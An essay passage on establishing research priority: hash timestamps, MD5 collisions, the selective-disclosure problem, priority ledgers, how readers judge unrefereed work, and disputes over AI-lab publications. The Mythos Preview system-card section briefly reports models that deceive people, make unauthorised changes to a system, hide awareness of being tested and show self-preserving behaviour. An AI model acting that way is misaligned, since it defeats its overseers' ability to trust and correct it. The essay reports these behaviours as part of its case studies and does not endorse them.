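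Stevens, Lenstra and de Weger (2007), in *Predicting the winner of the 2008 US Presidential Elections*, demonstrated the weakness with a mock prediction. They made twelve PDFs with the same MD5 hash, each naming a different person as the winner, including Barack Obama, John McCain and Paris Hilton. A year before the election, they published the hash and announced that it belonged to a document naming the winner.

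Each PDF contained a hidden image, which the researchers filled with bits chosen to give two documents the same hash. They merged the documents pair by pair, as in a knockout tournament, so twelve documents took eleven merges. Each merge took less than two days on a PlayStation 3 and an ordinary computer. After the election they could have shown the right PDF and deleted the others, and nobody could have told from that PDF alone that the others had existed.

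The researchers last changed that web page in March 2009, after the election, so the page alone doesn't show what it contained before. *PlayStation 3 used to predict next US president*, a notice dated 7 December 2007 from Stevens's institute, CWI, confirms that the site had opened a week earlier.

An author could try the same trick on Zenodo by uploading one of two files with the same MD5 hash, then replacing it with the other within the 30 days. The hash on the page would stay the same, so a reader would need a copy of the first file to notice the change. An honest author who records a hash elsewhere on the day of the deposit should therefore use SHA-256.

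SHA-256 may fail one day too. Haber and Stornetta pointed out that this would be worse for timestamps than for payments, because a payment that went through before the failure remains valid, while every old timestamp becomes doubtful. The owner can renew a timestamp by stamping the document and its old certificate together with a newer function before the old one breaks. In 1991 Haber and Stornetta thought stamping the certificate alone was enough, but a year later Bayer and colleagues showed that a forger who can produce files with the same hash could then attach the certificate to a different document.

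### What follows from a valid timestamp

If the hash function is sound and the proof is valid, a timestamp shows that a file existed, byte for byte, by the stated time. The file may be much older. To show that it is no older than a certain day, an author can include something nobody could have predicted, such as that morning's headlines. The headlines don't show when she had the idea, though, because she could have pasted them into an old draft.

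A timestamp doesn't prove **authorship**, because anyone who has a file can timestamp it. If the administrator emails her draft to a possible arXiv endorser, he could replace her name with his own and timestamp the result. She can protect herself by timestamping the draft before she sends it.

A digital signature gives some evidence of who signed a file. The author's software creates two linked keys, one she keeps secret and one she publishes. She signs the file with the secret key, and anyone can check the signature with the public one. A valid signature shows that someone with the secret key signed that exact file. Readers still need a reason to believe the key is hers, and she could have signed a text that someone else wrote.

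A timestamp also doesn't show that anyone could read the file. Haber and Stornetta considered this an advantage, because an inventor could prove the date of an idea without disclosing it. For a researcher it is often a drawback, because priority is credit for making a finding public first, and nobody can learn from, criticise or build on a 64-character hash. An author who stamps a file in March and publishes it in November can show that she had the text in March, but her priority dates from November.

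The timestamp is equally valid if the claim is false. Neither OpenTimestamps nor Zenodo checks whether a claim is true, though Zenodo does require that an upload look like research.

An early date does not show that a later author saw the work. Two people who read the same papers may well have the same idea within a few months, particularly in a field with a few hundred active researchers. Showing that one took the idea from the other requires other evidence, such as an email exchange or a copied mistake.

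### The author with 1,024 predictions

Suppose an author picks ten AI models due for release next year, each of which will either pass or fail an honesty test. There are 2^10, or 1,024, possible sets of answers. He writes a short script that creates a file for each set and timestamps them all. A year later he publishes the one file with all ten answers correct and deletes the other 1,023.

Someone can timestamp a separate file for every possible set of answers to ten yes-or-no questions, then a year later show only the file that proved correct. The file and its date are genuine. A reader who assumes it was his only file will be impressed, because if yes and no are equally likely for each question, the chance of guessing all ten answers is 1 in 1,024, or about 0.1%. But he was certain to have a correct file because he had covered every combination. Readers can't identify his other files from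 the blockchain, because the calendar servers mix his hashes with those of strangers.

Todd makes the same point with a smaller example. Someone produces a timestamped log to prove that a colleague said X in an online chat last year. If the person producing the log already knew then that X and Y would matter, they could have timestamped two conflicting logs and kept whichever turned out to be useful.

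The remedy is to publish the full list of hashes at the start, or at least how many there are. If the list has 1,024 entries, readers know that one of them had to be right. If it has 50 different entries, the chance that one is right by luck is 50 in 1,024, or about 5%. At the end the author should reveal all 50 files, so readers can also see how wrong the other 49 were.

A researcher could lie about how many files he has timestamped by publishing one hash and secretly stamping 1,023 other files. This doesn't help him if readers credit only hashes he published in advance under his own name, because he can't swap in one of the secret files afterwards. To cheat, he would have to publish each prediction from a different account and abandon the accounts that were wrong. A correct prediction from an account with a long history therefore deserves more credit than one from an account with a single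 post.

Research claims are usually vaguer than yes-or-no answers, and an author can exploit this without hiding anything. If she publishes several hundred loosely worded ideas about deceptive models, one of them will probably resemble a result that someone else publishes two years later.

### What a sound priority ledger contains

Some independent researchers keep a priority ledger, a dated list of their claims, to show that the claims predate someone else's publication. A good ledger lets a sceptical stranger check the claims easily.

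| Part | What a sound ledger holds | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Exact claim | A sentence specific enough to compare with a later paper | Wording so broad that dozens of papers would fit |
| File hash | The SHA-256 hash of the file that contains the claim, with a timestamp proof | Only an MD5 hash, or a file that no longer matches |
| Public link | An address where anyone can read the file | A hash without a file, or a text available only on request |
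| Date | A date that someone other than the author set, and the day the text became public | An earlier date that rests on the author's word |
| Version history | Every version, with changes to the claim marked | A claim that became more precise after the rival paper came out |
| Failed claims | Wrong predictions and abandoned ideas, numbered with the rest | Missing numbers, or a long list without a single failure |

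In her seventh entry, the administrator might state that telling one named model it has a reader makes it mention a colleague's suggestion at least six percentage points more often. She would link to her paper on Zenodo, give the hash and date, and mention that she corrected a table in June. If the effect didn't appear in two other models, she would add that too. Readers could then see that her claim covers one model, and that she has no priority over someone who later finds the effect in a different one.

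Numbering the entries is an old precaution from paper notebooks. Bayer and colleagues recommended linking a digital notebook's entries in sequence, because their order can matter as much as their dates. Haber and Stornetta suggested that a company could put the hash of every document in a daily log and timestamp only the log, which would also reveal whether anyone had destroyed a document. Similarly, an author could timestamp a hash of her ledger once a month. If she later removed an entry, the ledger would no longer match the earlier hashes.

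*Safety as Clarity* (2026), a self-described "Public Timestamp Record" on Zenodo, consists of six image files with MD5 hashes and a short description. According to the description, the author had already set out the framework on social platforms and in exchanges with AI systems, but it doesn't explain what the framework claims, so a reader can't compare the framework with a later paper. The deposit is evidence that the images existed around January 2026. Evidence for any earlier date has to come from the original posts, because an author could edit an image before uploading it.

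The Recursion Institute, a small independent group, offers stronger kinds of evidence in *The Evidentiary Record*, which lists notarised statements and emails exchanged with OpenAI in 2025. The emails have DKIM signatures, which a sender's mail server adds automatically and which can show that a message came from that company's server. However, the institute publishes the emails with some passages removed. The signature normally covers the whole body of a message, so a reader would need the unedited original to check it. A notary can confirm who swore to a statement and when, but not that the statement is true.

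The institute publishes excerpts from its conversations with AI models and releases the full archive only to journalists, lawyers, investigators and academic researchers on request. There may be good privacy reasons for this, but the general reader still faces the problem of the 1,024 files, because the institute chose the excerpts. The institute could reduce the problem without publishing anything private by posting a numbered list of hashes for all the conversations.

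### Archives that authors sign

A few people want to build signatures and hashes into the archive itself. In *ClawXiv*, Kornai (2026) proposes an archive for research that people write together with AI systems. A submitting author's software packs the paper, its source files and figures into a bundle with a list of every file's hash, and the author signs the list. Changing any file changes the bundle's identifier, so a reader can check a copy from any website without trusting the site. A separate log, in which each entry depends on the one before, records events such as adding a figure.

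The tools for making, signing and publishing a bundle exist. The worldwide network of copies and the system for classifying papers are still plans. Like Zenodo, ClawXiv wouldn't assess the quality of papers.

According to Kornai, if a language model drafts a paper and a person corrects a few sentences, the person's signature shows approval of the text, and calling it a claim of authorship would be false. He proposes storing the model's draft as a first layer and each person's edits as further signed layers, so that readers can see who changed what. This would be useful in alignment research, where many authors now write with language models. The procedure depends on the author depositing the real draft, and Kornai accepts that it can't replace good faith.

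An author's signature doesn't date a bundle, because the author controls both the key and the clock on her computer. She could also rewrite a log that nobody else has copied. To prove when a bundle existed, she has to publish it somewhere that sets its own date, or timestamp its hash.

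## When a claim to have been first holds

Suppose the database administrator's ledger is complete and accurate. Her paper on written reasoning has been public since 2 March, and in June a large lab publishes a similar result without mentioning her. So far the ledger shows only that her text came first, though she may well feel robbed.

Priority is the credit for making a finding public first. The sociologist Robert Merton argued in *Priorities in Scientific Discovery* (1957) that scientists fought bitterly over it because anyone may use a result once it is published, and the scientist keeps only other people's recognition that it was hers. Even some scientists who were modest about everything else fought over priority.

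In a later paper, *Singletons and Multiples in Scientific Discovery* (1961), Merton discussed cases where two or more people independently reach the same result, as Newton and Leibniz did with calculus and Darwin and Wallace did with natural selection. He argued that such multiple discoveries are the norm. Many never come to light, because a researcher who sees her result in someone else's paper usually drops the project and tells nobody.

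Multiple discovery happens because people in a field read the same papers, use the same tools and notice the same gaps. This is largely true of alignment research, a small field whose members read the same few forums. When a company releases a new model, many of them start testing it at once. If two of them report the same odd behaviour a month apart, the most likely explanation is that each found it independently because the model does behave that way.

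### Three claims that people run together

The administrator could be making any of three complaints about the lab, and each needs different evidence.

**"I published first"** holds if an independent researcher made her finding public before the lab published the same finding, and someone else set the date on her version. If the lab's staff ran the experiment in January and said nothing until June, she has priority if she published before June, even if they had the result before she did.

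An independent researcher who says a lab learned an idea from her has to show that her work reached the people who did the lab's research, for example through an email, a shared draft or a comment one of them left under her post. It must have reached them before they did the work, which may be months before they published. She also needs something in their paper that is hard to explain any other way. If she had listed one of her 400 test questions twice by mistake, and the lab's list also had that question twice, that would be strong evidence, though an admission would be stronger.

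The claim **"they should have cited me"** can hold even if the lab copied nothing. Researchers are expected to cite the work they used and the closest earlier work that a reasonable search would have found. A researcher making this claim therefore has to show that her paper was relevant and that the lab could have found it in time. The lab could easily and honestly miss a paper on Zenodo that search engines don't index. The omission becomes harder to excuse if she writes to the lab and it still doesn't cite her in the next version.

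People often assume that if someone published an idea first, a lab that published it later must have learned it from her. The administrator can be right that she published first even if nobody at the lab has heard of her. A lab can also learn an idea from an outsider and credit her properly, in which case there is nothing to complain about.

Some ledgers confusingly describe their contents as "prior art", a patent law term for earlier public disclosures that can stop someone from patenting an invention as new. Making such a disclosure doesn't give anyone a right to be cited. Copyright doesn't help much either, because it protects an author's wording but not their ideas.

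### The usual argument from a ledger

Authors who keep ledgers tend to conclude that others took a result from them because their own text is earlier and the result resembles it.

A claim to have been first can fail if its date rests on the author's word. *Does anyone ACTUALLY believe in safety?*, a post on the forum of the model-sharing site Hugging Face, dates a set of claims by the oldest commit for each file. Since an author can choose a commit's date, a reader would want to see a copy that somebody else made at the time.

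The same post illustrates the problem with relying on resemblance. Its author claims to have documented functional emotional states in language models years before the field confirmed them. The clearest code offered as evidence is dated November 2024 and includes a database column called "emotionalState", where the software has to store an emotional state for the AI system. Even if that date is right, the column is a feature that a programmer designed. It doesn't show that anyone had discovered a network developing, without being designed to, an internal state that works like an emotion.

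When claims are vague, their resemblance to later work is almost no evidence of priority. Suppose a ledger contains 40 loose statements about how advanced models behave, such as "models will hide their reasoning under pressure". A lab then publishes a long report, and each statement has a 10% chance of matching something in it by luck. If the matches are independent, the ledger's author has about a 98.5% chance (1 − 0.9^40) of finding at least one, and should expect about four.

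| Chance that one statement matches by luck | Chance of at least one match among 40 |
|---|---|
| 10% | 98.5% |
| 1% | 33% |
| 0.1% | 4% |

Loose statements about one subject overlap, so real matches would tend to cluster. An author is then somewhat more likely to find no matches, but also more likely to find eight or ten and think luck can't explain so many. The 10% is only an illustration. Measuring it for a real ledger requires agreeing beforehand on what counts as a match, and ledgers rarely include a definition.

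How far a match should change a reader's mind depends on how much more likely it is if the lab copied than if it didn't. A match with the loose ledger is 98.5% likely even if the lab didn't copy, and at most 100% likely if it did, a ratio of at most about 1.015. A reader who put the chance of copying at 5% before seeing the match should therefore raise it to at most about 5.07%.

A repeated mistake is stronger evidence of copying than many shared themes. If copying would certainly have reproduced the administrator's error, and the lab had only a one in a thousand chance of making it independently, the likelihood ratio would be 1,000. The same reader's confidence that the lab copied would rise from 5% to about 98%.

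Even when the first two steps hold, the third doesn't follow without evidence that the author's work reached the other side.

### What outsiders can fairly complain about

Unaffiliated authors are sometimes right to complain, because large labs do overlook outside work. Labs sometimes omit even groups they know well, so they can also miss a preprint by someone they don't know. Anthropic, for example, revised its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, a report on the two models' abilities and risks, two days after publication to note that the nonprofit Center for AI Safety (CAIS) had contributed to one of the evaluations.

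Labs can overlook outside work for ordinary reasons. Staff write these reports around a model's release and have little time to search Zenodo for related theories. An outside paper may also use its own terms, so a search for the standard ones wouldn't find it. Neither reason involves bad faith, but the effect on the outside author is the same. I know of no count of how often this happens, and one would be hard to make because most authors whom labs overlook are overlooked by everyone else too.

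The outsider also has little power to find out what happened. The lab has the emails, drafts and records of who read what, and it doesn't have to show them to her. If it publishes a report on its own website, no outside editor has to review it. If the lab were part of an American university that takes federal research money, she could make a formal complaint, because the federal definition of plagiarism covers ideas as well as words and the university must have a procedure for handling allegations. A company doing research with its own money doesn't have to have one.

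When an independent researcher claims that others learned an idea from her, the people she suspects hold most of the evidence she needs. That is unfair to her, and a lack of proof doesn't show that they are innocent. But a weak resemblance between their work and hers is still weak evidence. She can claim only what her evidence supports, and it may be both true and easy to show that she published first.

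### Sparse autoencoders

Sparse autoencoders, which Joseph Bloom switched to halfway through his grant, break the activity inside a language model into features that people can often recognise. Researchers outside the large labs worked on them at the same time as Anthropic, and both groups left public records of their work.

Anthropic's *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) studied how a network can represent more features than it has neurons by letting the features overlap. It proposed dictionary learning, a family of methods that describe each signal as a mixture of a few parts from a large set, as one way to separate the features.

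Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge, then at the start-up Conjecture, tried a very simple version of this. Conjecture's *[Interim research report] Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders* appeared on the Alignment Forum in 2022. The three made artificial data by mixing features they had chosen, and were slightly surprised to find that a sparse autoencoder could recover those features. The results from a small language model were less clear and, they thought, needed further experiments. They published anyway so that others could start work, and wrote that the post was "not intended to be a polished research product".

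In September 2023, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues released the preprint *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, which applied sparse autoencoders to two small open models. They had GPT-4 describe each feature, then tested how well another model could predict the feature's activity from the description. The features scored higher than individual neurons and than directions found with older methods, though the advantage shrank in later layers. A typical training run took under an hour on one graphics processor.

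This research was independent in the broad sense and nearly so in the narrow sense. The first three authors gave Gmail addresses, and Robert Huben listed no institution. The Long-Term Future Fund funded Logan Riggs, Open Philanthropy funded Huben, and MATS supported Cunningham. The fifth author, Sharkey, was by then at Apollo Research.

On 4 October 2023 Anthropic published *Towards Monosemanticity*, in which Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) trained sparse autoencoders on 8 billion samples of activity from a one-layer language model and examined one set of 4,096 features in detail. They used far more data than Cunningham and colleagues, who had between 5 million and 50 million samples, but studied a simpler model.

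Who published first depends on how one words the finding. Conjecture published the demonstration on artificial data first. Cunningham and colleagues published a full paper on interpretable features in a language model a few weeks before Anthropic did. None of the three was the first to use a sparse autoencoder on what a network had learned, so none can claim to have invented sparse autoencoders for interpretability. Bricken and colleagues point out that Subramanian and others had already used one on word embeddings, the lists of numbers with which a program represents words, and that Yun and others had applied a different kind of dictionary learning to a language model.

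Cunningham and colleagues date the Conjecture report to 2023 in their reference list, while *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025), which cites all the groups, dates it to 2022. The discrepancy doesn't affect the order, because everyone involved treats the report as earlier. The outsiders' priority dates from their September preprint, not from the peer-reviewed version, which appeared in the proceedings of a major conference as Huben, Cunningham and colleagues (2024), with the authors in a different order.

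**Anthropic may have learned from the outsiders**, as there is evidence of contact between them. Sharkey, Braun and Millidge thanked Trenton Bricken, later the first author of Anthropic's paper, for comments on their report. According to *[Replication] Conjecture's Sparse Coding in Toy Models*, a forum post about repeating the experiment on artificial data, Bricken had repeated it too, at Anthropic. Cunningham and colleagues thanked Adam Jermyn, one of Bricken's co-authors, for feedback on an earlier version of their paper.

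Anthropic's researchers therefore knew about the outside work before they published, and it probably influenced them. But Anthropic had already proposed dictionary learning, and Conjecture's report opens with Anthropic's results on superposition. Bricken and colleagues write that they were trying several approaches at once. Ideas passed in both directions, and I doubt even the people involved could say exactly how much each group influenced the other.

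The citations keep this from being a dispute. Bricken and colleagues describe the outsiders' work as a "parallel investigation" with "very similar themes" and go through the forum posts one by one. They write that Sharkey and his co-authors "deserve credit" for concentrating on sparse autoencoders when Anthropic was only exploring them as one option. Cunningham and colleagues write that the Conjecture report motivated their work. They reasonably don't cite Anthropic's paper, which came out after theirs.

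The outsiders helped their claim by publishing an unfinished result early and describing their method precisely enough for others to repeat. Conjecture's original code was proprietary, so the people who repeated the experiment wrote and released their own. The outsiders also knew people at the lab, which mattered. The case is good evidence that a lab can credit outside work generously, but an author with no contacts there can't count on the same treatment.

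### A disputed claim about a system card

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview is dated 7 April 2026. It is 244 pages long, according to Ars Technica's *AI on the couch* (2026), and covers the model's abilities, its behaviour in tests and how it describes its own condition. Several people outside Anthropic have since reported that the card resembles their earlier work.

*Systemic Convergence* (2026), a record on Zenodo, makes the most serious allegation, which is unproven. It alleges that Anthropic built on the author's earlier research without credit, and it matches three kinds of behaviour in the system card with concepts from that research. For instance, it matches unauthorised changes to a system with "Evidence Spoliation", and unspoken awareness of being tested with "Meta-Cognitive Dissociation".

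The record's second version is dated 5 May 2026, 28 days after the system card. An earlier first version wouldn't change much, because nobody outside Anthropic could have compared the card with other work before the card came out on 7 April. The record can therefore show when its author made the accusation, but any claim to priority depends on the earlier work it refers to. A reader would have to find that work and check that the matching wording was there before 7 April.

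The record contains eight files, about 300 megabytes in total. One is a PDF comparing the system card with the author's research, and according to the notes, the new version adds screen recordings of conversations with AI models. Two of the files have the same MD5 hash and size, so they are almost certainly copies of one document. The recordings may show how a model behaved in those conversations, but they can't show what anyone at Anthropic had read.

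Emails could be stronger evidence. The notes are meant to include records of when the author shared the research with Anthropic, but the version of 5 May does not yet contain them. If the emails are published with their full technical headers and predate the relevant work at Anthropic, they would establish that the research had reached the company. The recipient would still matter, because a message to a researcher who worked on the system card would be much better evidence than one to a general support address.

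The record's title and description also partly conflict. The title presents the system card as "an independent validation" of the author's research, while the description alleges that Anthropic took its methods from that research. If Anthropic's staff had never seen the research, their findings would support it independently. If they did take their methods from it, the agreement is weaker evidence, because they would have been looking for the results it described.

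The allegation may still be true, but the evidence on record so far is mainly resemblance, and other authors have found resemblances to the same system card.

*From AI garbage to Mythos* (2026) lists five structural elements that it says the card shares with documents from a small company. It is more careful than most papers of this kind because it claims only that the documents came first, and disclaims any suggestion that Anthropic derived the patterns from them. If someone had 40 loose patterns to choose from, each with the 10% chance of a match assumed above, the chance of five or more matches would be about 37%. The company's documents run to 8 April, a day after the card, so a reader should also check that none of the five elements depends on the documents from that last day.

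*Lineage Statement* (2026), by one of the same authors, describes Claude Opus 4.6 as the first industrial version of a framework that his company had released two days before the model. Nobody could have designed and trained a large model in two days, so copying is impossible even if the framework came first and the model resembles it. The paper puts the gap for Claude Mythos Preview at 63 days, but Anthropic was using an early version of that model internally by 24 February, which reduces the gap to three weeks.

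Chávez Juárez compares Anthropic's system cards from May 2025 to April 2026 and finds what his own theory of "structural viability" predicts. He doesn't accuse anyone of taking ideas. According to his comparison, Anthropic was already reporting self-preserving behaviour in its models in the May 2025 card. Anyone who says Anthropic got the subject from outside would need to point to work earlier than that card.

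These researchers have quite different theories and can't all be the source of the same findings. A 244-page document about a model that sometimes deceives people and seems distressed will overlap with many theories about such models.

The best response comes from another author, who is asking for $7,500 on Manifund to run *Two pre-registered experiments on findings from the Claude Mythos Preview System Card*. The author sees an overlap between the card and 40 earlier documented cases of behaviour in six AI systems, but doesn't claim that it confirms a theory, concedes that the similarity "could be partly an artifact of motivated reading", and proposes to test it. In one experiment, models would answer 20 factual questions, once in plain wording and once buried in dense prose, and the author would count how often they corrected themselves mid-answer. The author would post the plan on Zenodo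 first and publish the results whether or not they showed the predicted effect.

A successful experiment would show that the author can predict something specific, which matching old sentences to a new report can't show. It still wouldn't prove priority over Anthropic.

### An enzyme system and a chatbot

A dispute in biology raises a harder problem, because the person who says he was first had been giving his findings to the other side's product.

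On 23 September 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude had identified an unusual system in viruses that infect bacteria. The system combines a reverse transcriptase, an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA, with a repeating pattern of DNA next to the enzyme's gene. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, 950 AI agents searched for 21 hours, picked out 3,500 of these enzymes and narrowed them to 20 before one agent noticed the pattern. Nobody yet knows what the system does, and the work hasn't been peer reviewed.

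Days later Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said that his group had been studying the same system for four years. The group hadn't published, but he told the New York Times that it had used Claude for three years to write code and draft manuscripts, and had given it key findings in the process (*Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?*, The Irish Times, 2026). Mestre is concerned that Anthropic may have used this material to train later models. He presents this as a possibility that people should take seriously, and his evidence supports a claim of that strength.

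Anthropic replied that it knew of no published work describing the system, that Claude "was also not trained on any user transcripts", and that its biologists had no access to those transcripts. According to NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?*, there is no established evidence that Anthropic used the group's unpublished work.

Anthropic has priority on the first claim in the strict sense, because it made the finding public first. Mestre's group may well have had the finding earlier. He says the group identified the central combination more than a year ago, and its dated drafts could confirm this. Its conversations with Claude could too, and Anthropic may have kept its own record of them, which would be better evidence than authors usually have for dating an idea.

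The resemblance is also much closer than in the system card dispute. Mestre calls it "essentially the same finding" and names particular molecules found together, whereas the others point to a shared theme. Other biologists can judge this once his manuscript is public. Still, Anthropic acknowledges that earlier researchers had found the enzyme itself, so a second group could have noticed the pattern in the neighbouring DNA independently.

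The remaining question is whether the finding reached Anthropic from Copenhagen through Claude. There was at least a possible route, which most people who claim priority can't show. Anthropic denies that the finding reached it this way, and outsiders can't check because they can't see what the company trained its models on. An auditor with access could search the training data for the group's text. Anthropic could also publish the agents' full logs and the exact prompts, which its scientists hadn't described when they announced the result. If the agents worked out the pattern from the raw sequences, the logs should show it, though a hint absorbed in training might still have led the model to look in the right place sooner.

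Anthropic could hardly have cited an unpublished manuscript, but it can still acknowledge the Copenhagen group's work now, as its interpretability researchers did for the parallel work on sparse autoencoders.

A similar dispute arose when OpenAI announced a solution to a long-standing mathematical problem and a leading mathematician pointed out that he had been using the company's models to work on it for some time. Alignment researchers are in the same position whenever they use a lab's models to draft a paper about them. An author who worries about this can timestamp her draft before pasting it into a chatbot, check whether her account allows training on her conversations, or use an open model on her own computer, though publishing early protects her better than any of these.

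### How to ask for a correction

The administrator should start by writing to the lab's authors, whose paper will usually give an address for correspondence. She can send a short message that links to her paper of 2 March, says it reports the same effect in one open model, and asks them to cite it in their next version. She doesn't have to prove that anyone copied her to ask for a citation. If she suspects they did, she can ask whether they had seen her paper. If she accuses them in the first email, they will probably pass it to the company's lawyers, and then nobody who could add the citation will reply.

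Asking for a correction works best with documents that their authors can easily change. Anthropic corrected the Mythos Preview system card the day after its date, removing a quotation that came from the wrong model and updating findings by Eleos AI, which studies AI welfare. In June, Anthropic took two days to add the note about CAIS. Eleos and CAIS both work with Anthropic and presumably knew whom to contact. A stranger may wait longer, and should give the authors a few weeks before trying anything else.

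If they don't answer, she can comment in public. She can reply under a forum post, some conferences take public comments on their review site, and PubPeer accepts comments on published papers. Bricken and colleagues published comments from outside researchers with their paper, including a replication by Neel Nanda, but only from people they had invited. Her comment should only show the two passages side by side with their dates. Readers can judge the similarity themselves, and she will have less to retract if she turns out to have missed an even earlier paper.

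She can also revise her own preprint without anyone's permission, adding a paragraph on how her result differs from the lab's for readers who find her paper first. She should leave the original claim unchanged and mark what she has added, or she will look as if she had adjusted the claim to fit. The lab's researchers can also revise their paper on arXiv to add a missing citation, and the old version will stay available.

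A complaint to a journal or conference is the last resort. The editor or programme chair will normally ask the authors to respond, and can then request a correction or, if there was plagiarism, retract the paper. This takes months and needs much stronger evidence than a missing citation. Most editors will treat a missed preprint as an oversight to fix in the next version, and I think they are right to. If the lab published its result only as a system card or a blog post, there is no editor to complain to, so the researcher can only write to the authors and comment in public.

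## Why readers believe or ignore unrefereed work

When the administrator writes to a lab to ask for a citation, the recipient has to decide whether to read her paper. He has never heard of her, no journal has reviewed the work, and reading fifteen pages carefully would take about two hours. He will probably look at the first page and guess whether the rest is worth reading.

A paper's credibility is what a reader can reasonably infer about it before checking it, while its correctness is whether its claims are true. The administrator's result may well be right, but the recipient may still be reasonable to close the file, because he can infer little from her name and abstract. A mistaken paper from a respected group can stay credible until somebody finds the mistake. Credibility also depends on the reader, since a friend who watched the administrator run her experiment has grounds for trusting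 it that a stranger lacks.

### Sorting a thousand papers

Suppose a researcher receives 1,000 unsolicited papers over several years, and 2% of them are both sound and new. (These figures are invented, since nobody has measured the real ones for alignment.) Reading them all at two hours each would take her 2,000 hours, about a working year, and she would find 20 good papers, or one for every 100 hours.

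Suppose 20 of 1,000 unrefereed papers are good, and a reader decides to read only papers with some visible signal of quality, such as released code. If 80% of the good papers and 10% of the rest have that signal, she reads 16 good papers and 98 others, so about 14% of the papers she reads are good.

The signal is eight times as common among good papers as among the others, yet 86% of the papers that have it are not good. It still makes sense for her to use it, because she now spends about 14 hours per good paper instead of 100. The harm falls on the people who wrote the four good papers she never opens.

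| Change to the example | Chance that a paper with the signal is good |
|---|---|
| None | 14% |
| All good papers have the signal, instead of 80% | 17% |
| Only 1% of the other papers have it, instead of 10% | 62% |
| 20% of all the papers are good, instead of 2% | 67% |

A sign of quality is most useful to readers when weak papers rarely have it. Fluent prose no longer helps them much, because someone with a weak paper can now get it from a language model.

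The last row shows why readers trust a known group more than a stranger who offers the same evidence. If a fifth of the group's papers are good, the next one has a 67% chance of being good if its code is released. The extra trust need not be snobbery, but it assumes the group's record is ten times better than the stranger's, which few readers have checked.

A second, independent signal with the same rates would raise the 14% to about 57%. In practice signals overlap, because careful authors tend to both release code and preregister, and an author who relies on a chatbot can produce a tidy version of both in an afternoon.

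### Comparing the usual signals

| Signal | What a reader may infer | How a weak paper can have it | Can an unaffiliated author get it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affiliation | An employer chose the author, and colleagues may have read the draft | Good institutions also publish mistakes | No, short of a job or fellowship |
| arXiv endorsement | An active author thought the paper suited the field | Endorsers needn't check the result | Yes, if somebody answers her email |
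| Open data and code | Anyone could look for errors | Perhaps nobody has looked | Yes, at almost no cost |
| Preregistration | The author named her test before reporting the result | She ran the experiment first and registered afterwards | Yes, at no cost |
| Replication | Another team got the same result | Both teams used the same faulty measure | Only if another team volunteers |
| Named reviewers | An identifiable person read the paper and stands by the review | The reviewer is a friend or works in a different field | Only through a venue or a willing expert |

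Of the signals readers can use to judge unrefereed work, replication is the hardest to fake, and named review is probably next. An unaffiliated author can't produce either by herself. Open code and a registered plan are easy to supply, even for a weak paper, so readers should give them less weight.

Open code also makes papers faster to check. If each of the 98 weak papers came with a script that exposed its problem within 15 minutes, the researcher would get through all 114 papers in about 57 hours, or three and a half hours per good paper. An unknown author may gain more from a script that reproduces her main table in one step than from any badge, because the script lets a busy reader quickly decide whether to read on.

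### What reviewers say and what they do

*Credibility of preprints* (Soderberg, Errington and Nosek, 2020) surveyed 3,759 researchers from many disciplines about how they judge preprints. Respondents rated open data and materials, and independent verification of the author's claims, as highly important. They gave less weight to who the author was and what other people thought of the paper. This should encourage independent researchers, who can post their data more easily than they can get a job with a well-known employer.

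Experiments on peer review suggest that authors' names matter more than researchers admit in surveys. *Reviewer bias in single- versus double-blind peer review* (Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin, 2017) reports an experiment at WSDM, a conference on web search and data mining. Each of 500 submissions went to four reviewers, only two of whom could see the authors' names and institutions.

The reviewers who saw authors' names were more likely than those who didn't to recommend papers by famous authors and papers from top universities or companies. Seeing the names multiplied the odds of a favourable recommendation by 2.1 for papers from top companies, and by around 1.6 for papers by famous authors and for papers from top universities. If reviewers who couldn't see the names had a 25% chance of recommending a paper from a top company, those who could would have about a 41% chance. Reviewers who saw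 names also volunteered to review 22% fewer papers, and preferred those from well-known institutions.

In *Nobel and novice*, Huber and colleagues (2022) invited more than 3,300 researchers to review the same finance paper, written by a Nobel laureate and a little-known research associate. They varied which author's name, if any, appeared on it. When only the laureate's name appeared, 23% of reviewers recommended rejection, compared with 48% when no name appeared and 65% when only the associate's name did. More people also agreed to review the paper when they thought the laureate had written it.

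As the example of the thousand papers shows, readers can reasonably use an author's name to decide what to open. Reviewers in both experiments had the whole paper, so they needed the name much less. They might say that no reviewer can check every step, and that an author's good record makes the unchecked steps safer to trust. This could justify a small difference, but I doubt it justifies the difference between 23% and 65% for the same text.

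Huber and colleagues tested only one paper, with two authors of very unequal prominence, so the gap is probably smaller for more typical authors. The WSDM experiment is closer to an alignment author's situation because it covered hundreds of computer science papers. None of the three studies is about alignment, and none measured what happens to an author who lists no institution.

Some conferences hide authors' names, which should help unknown authors, but it helps less in a field where people post their work on a forum under their own names before submitting it. Outsiders can also face small obstacles before anyone reads their work. According to Algorithmic Learning Theory's *Submission instructions* for its 12 October 2026 deadline, the submission site automatically activates accounts with an institutional email, while accounts without one can wait up to two weeks for moderation. An author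 without an institutional email who heard about the conference ten days before the deadline could miss it because of that wait alone.

### A stricter code for safety claims

Readers could agree on what evidence a safety claim needs instead of relying on names. Navaie (2026) argues in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* that the ordinary standards of machine learning are too weak for this. Most machine-learning papers show that a system can do something and report its average performance. A safety paper often has to show that a system won't do something, even when people try to make it. Rare failures may also matter more than the average, in which case readers mainly need to know about those failures.

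Navaie proposes eight principles:

1. Preregister the study and release code, data and models, unless release would be dangerous.
2. Report every result, including failures, along with funding and conflicts of interest.
3. Claim no more than the evidence supports.
4. Have somebody independent try to break the result.
5. Keep the files in versioned, citable form.
6. Make red-teaming, a deliberate search for failures, a normal part of review.
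7. Maintain a list of known uncertainties.
8. Label speculation as speculation and guard against bias. (The paper's scoring guide replaces this with advice to decision-makers on how far to rely on the claim.)

The demands depend on how the claim will be used. For early conceptual work, an author need only label conjectures, list uncertainties and disclose conflicts of interest. For an experiment meant to guide other research, Navaie asks for a preregistration or analysis plan, a full report that includes null results, and a package that lets others repeat the work. The administrator can do all of this on OSF and Zenodo in a few extra evenings.

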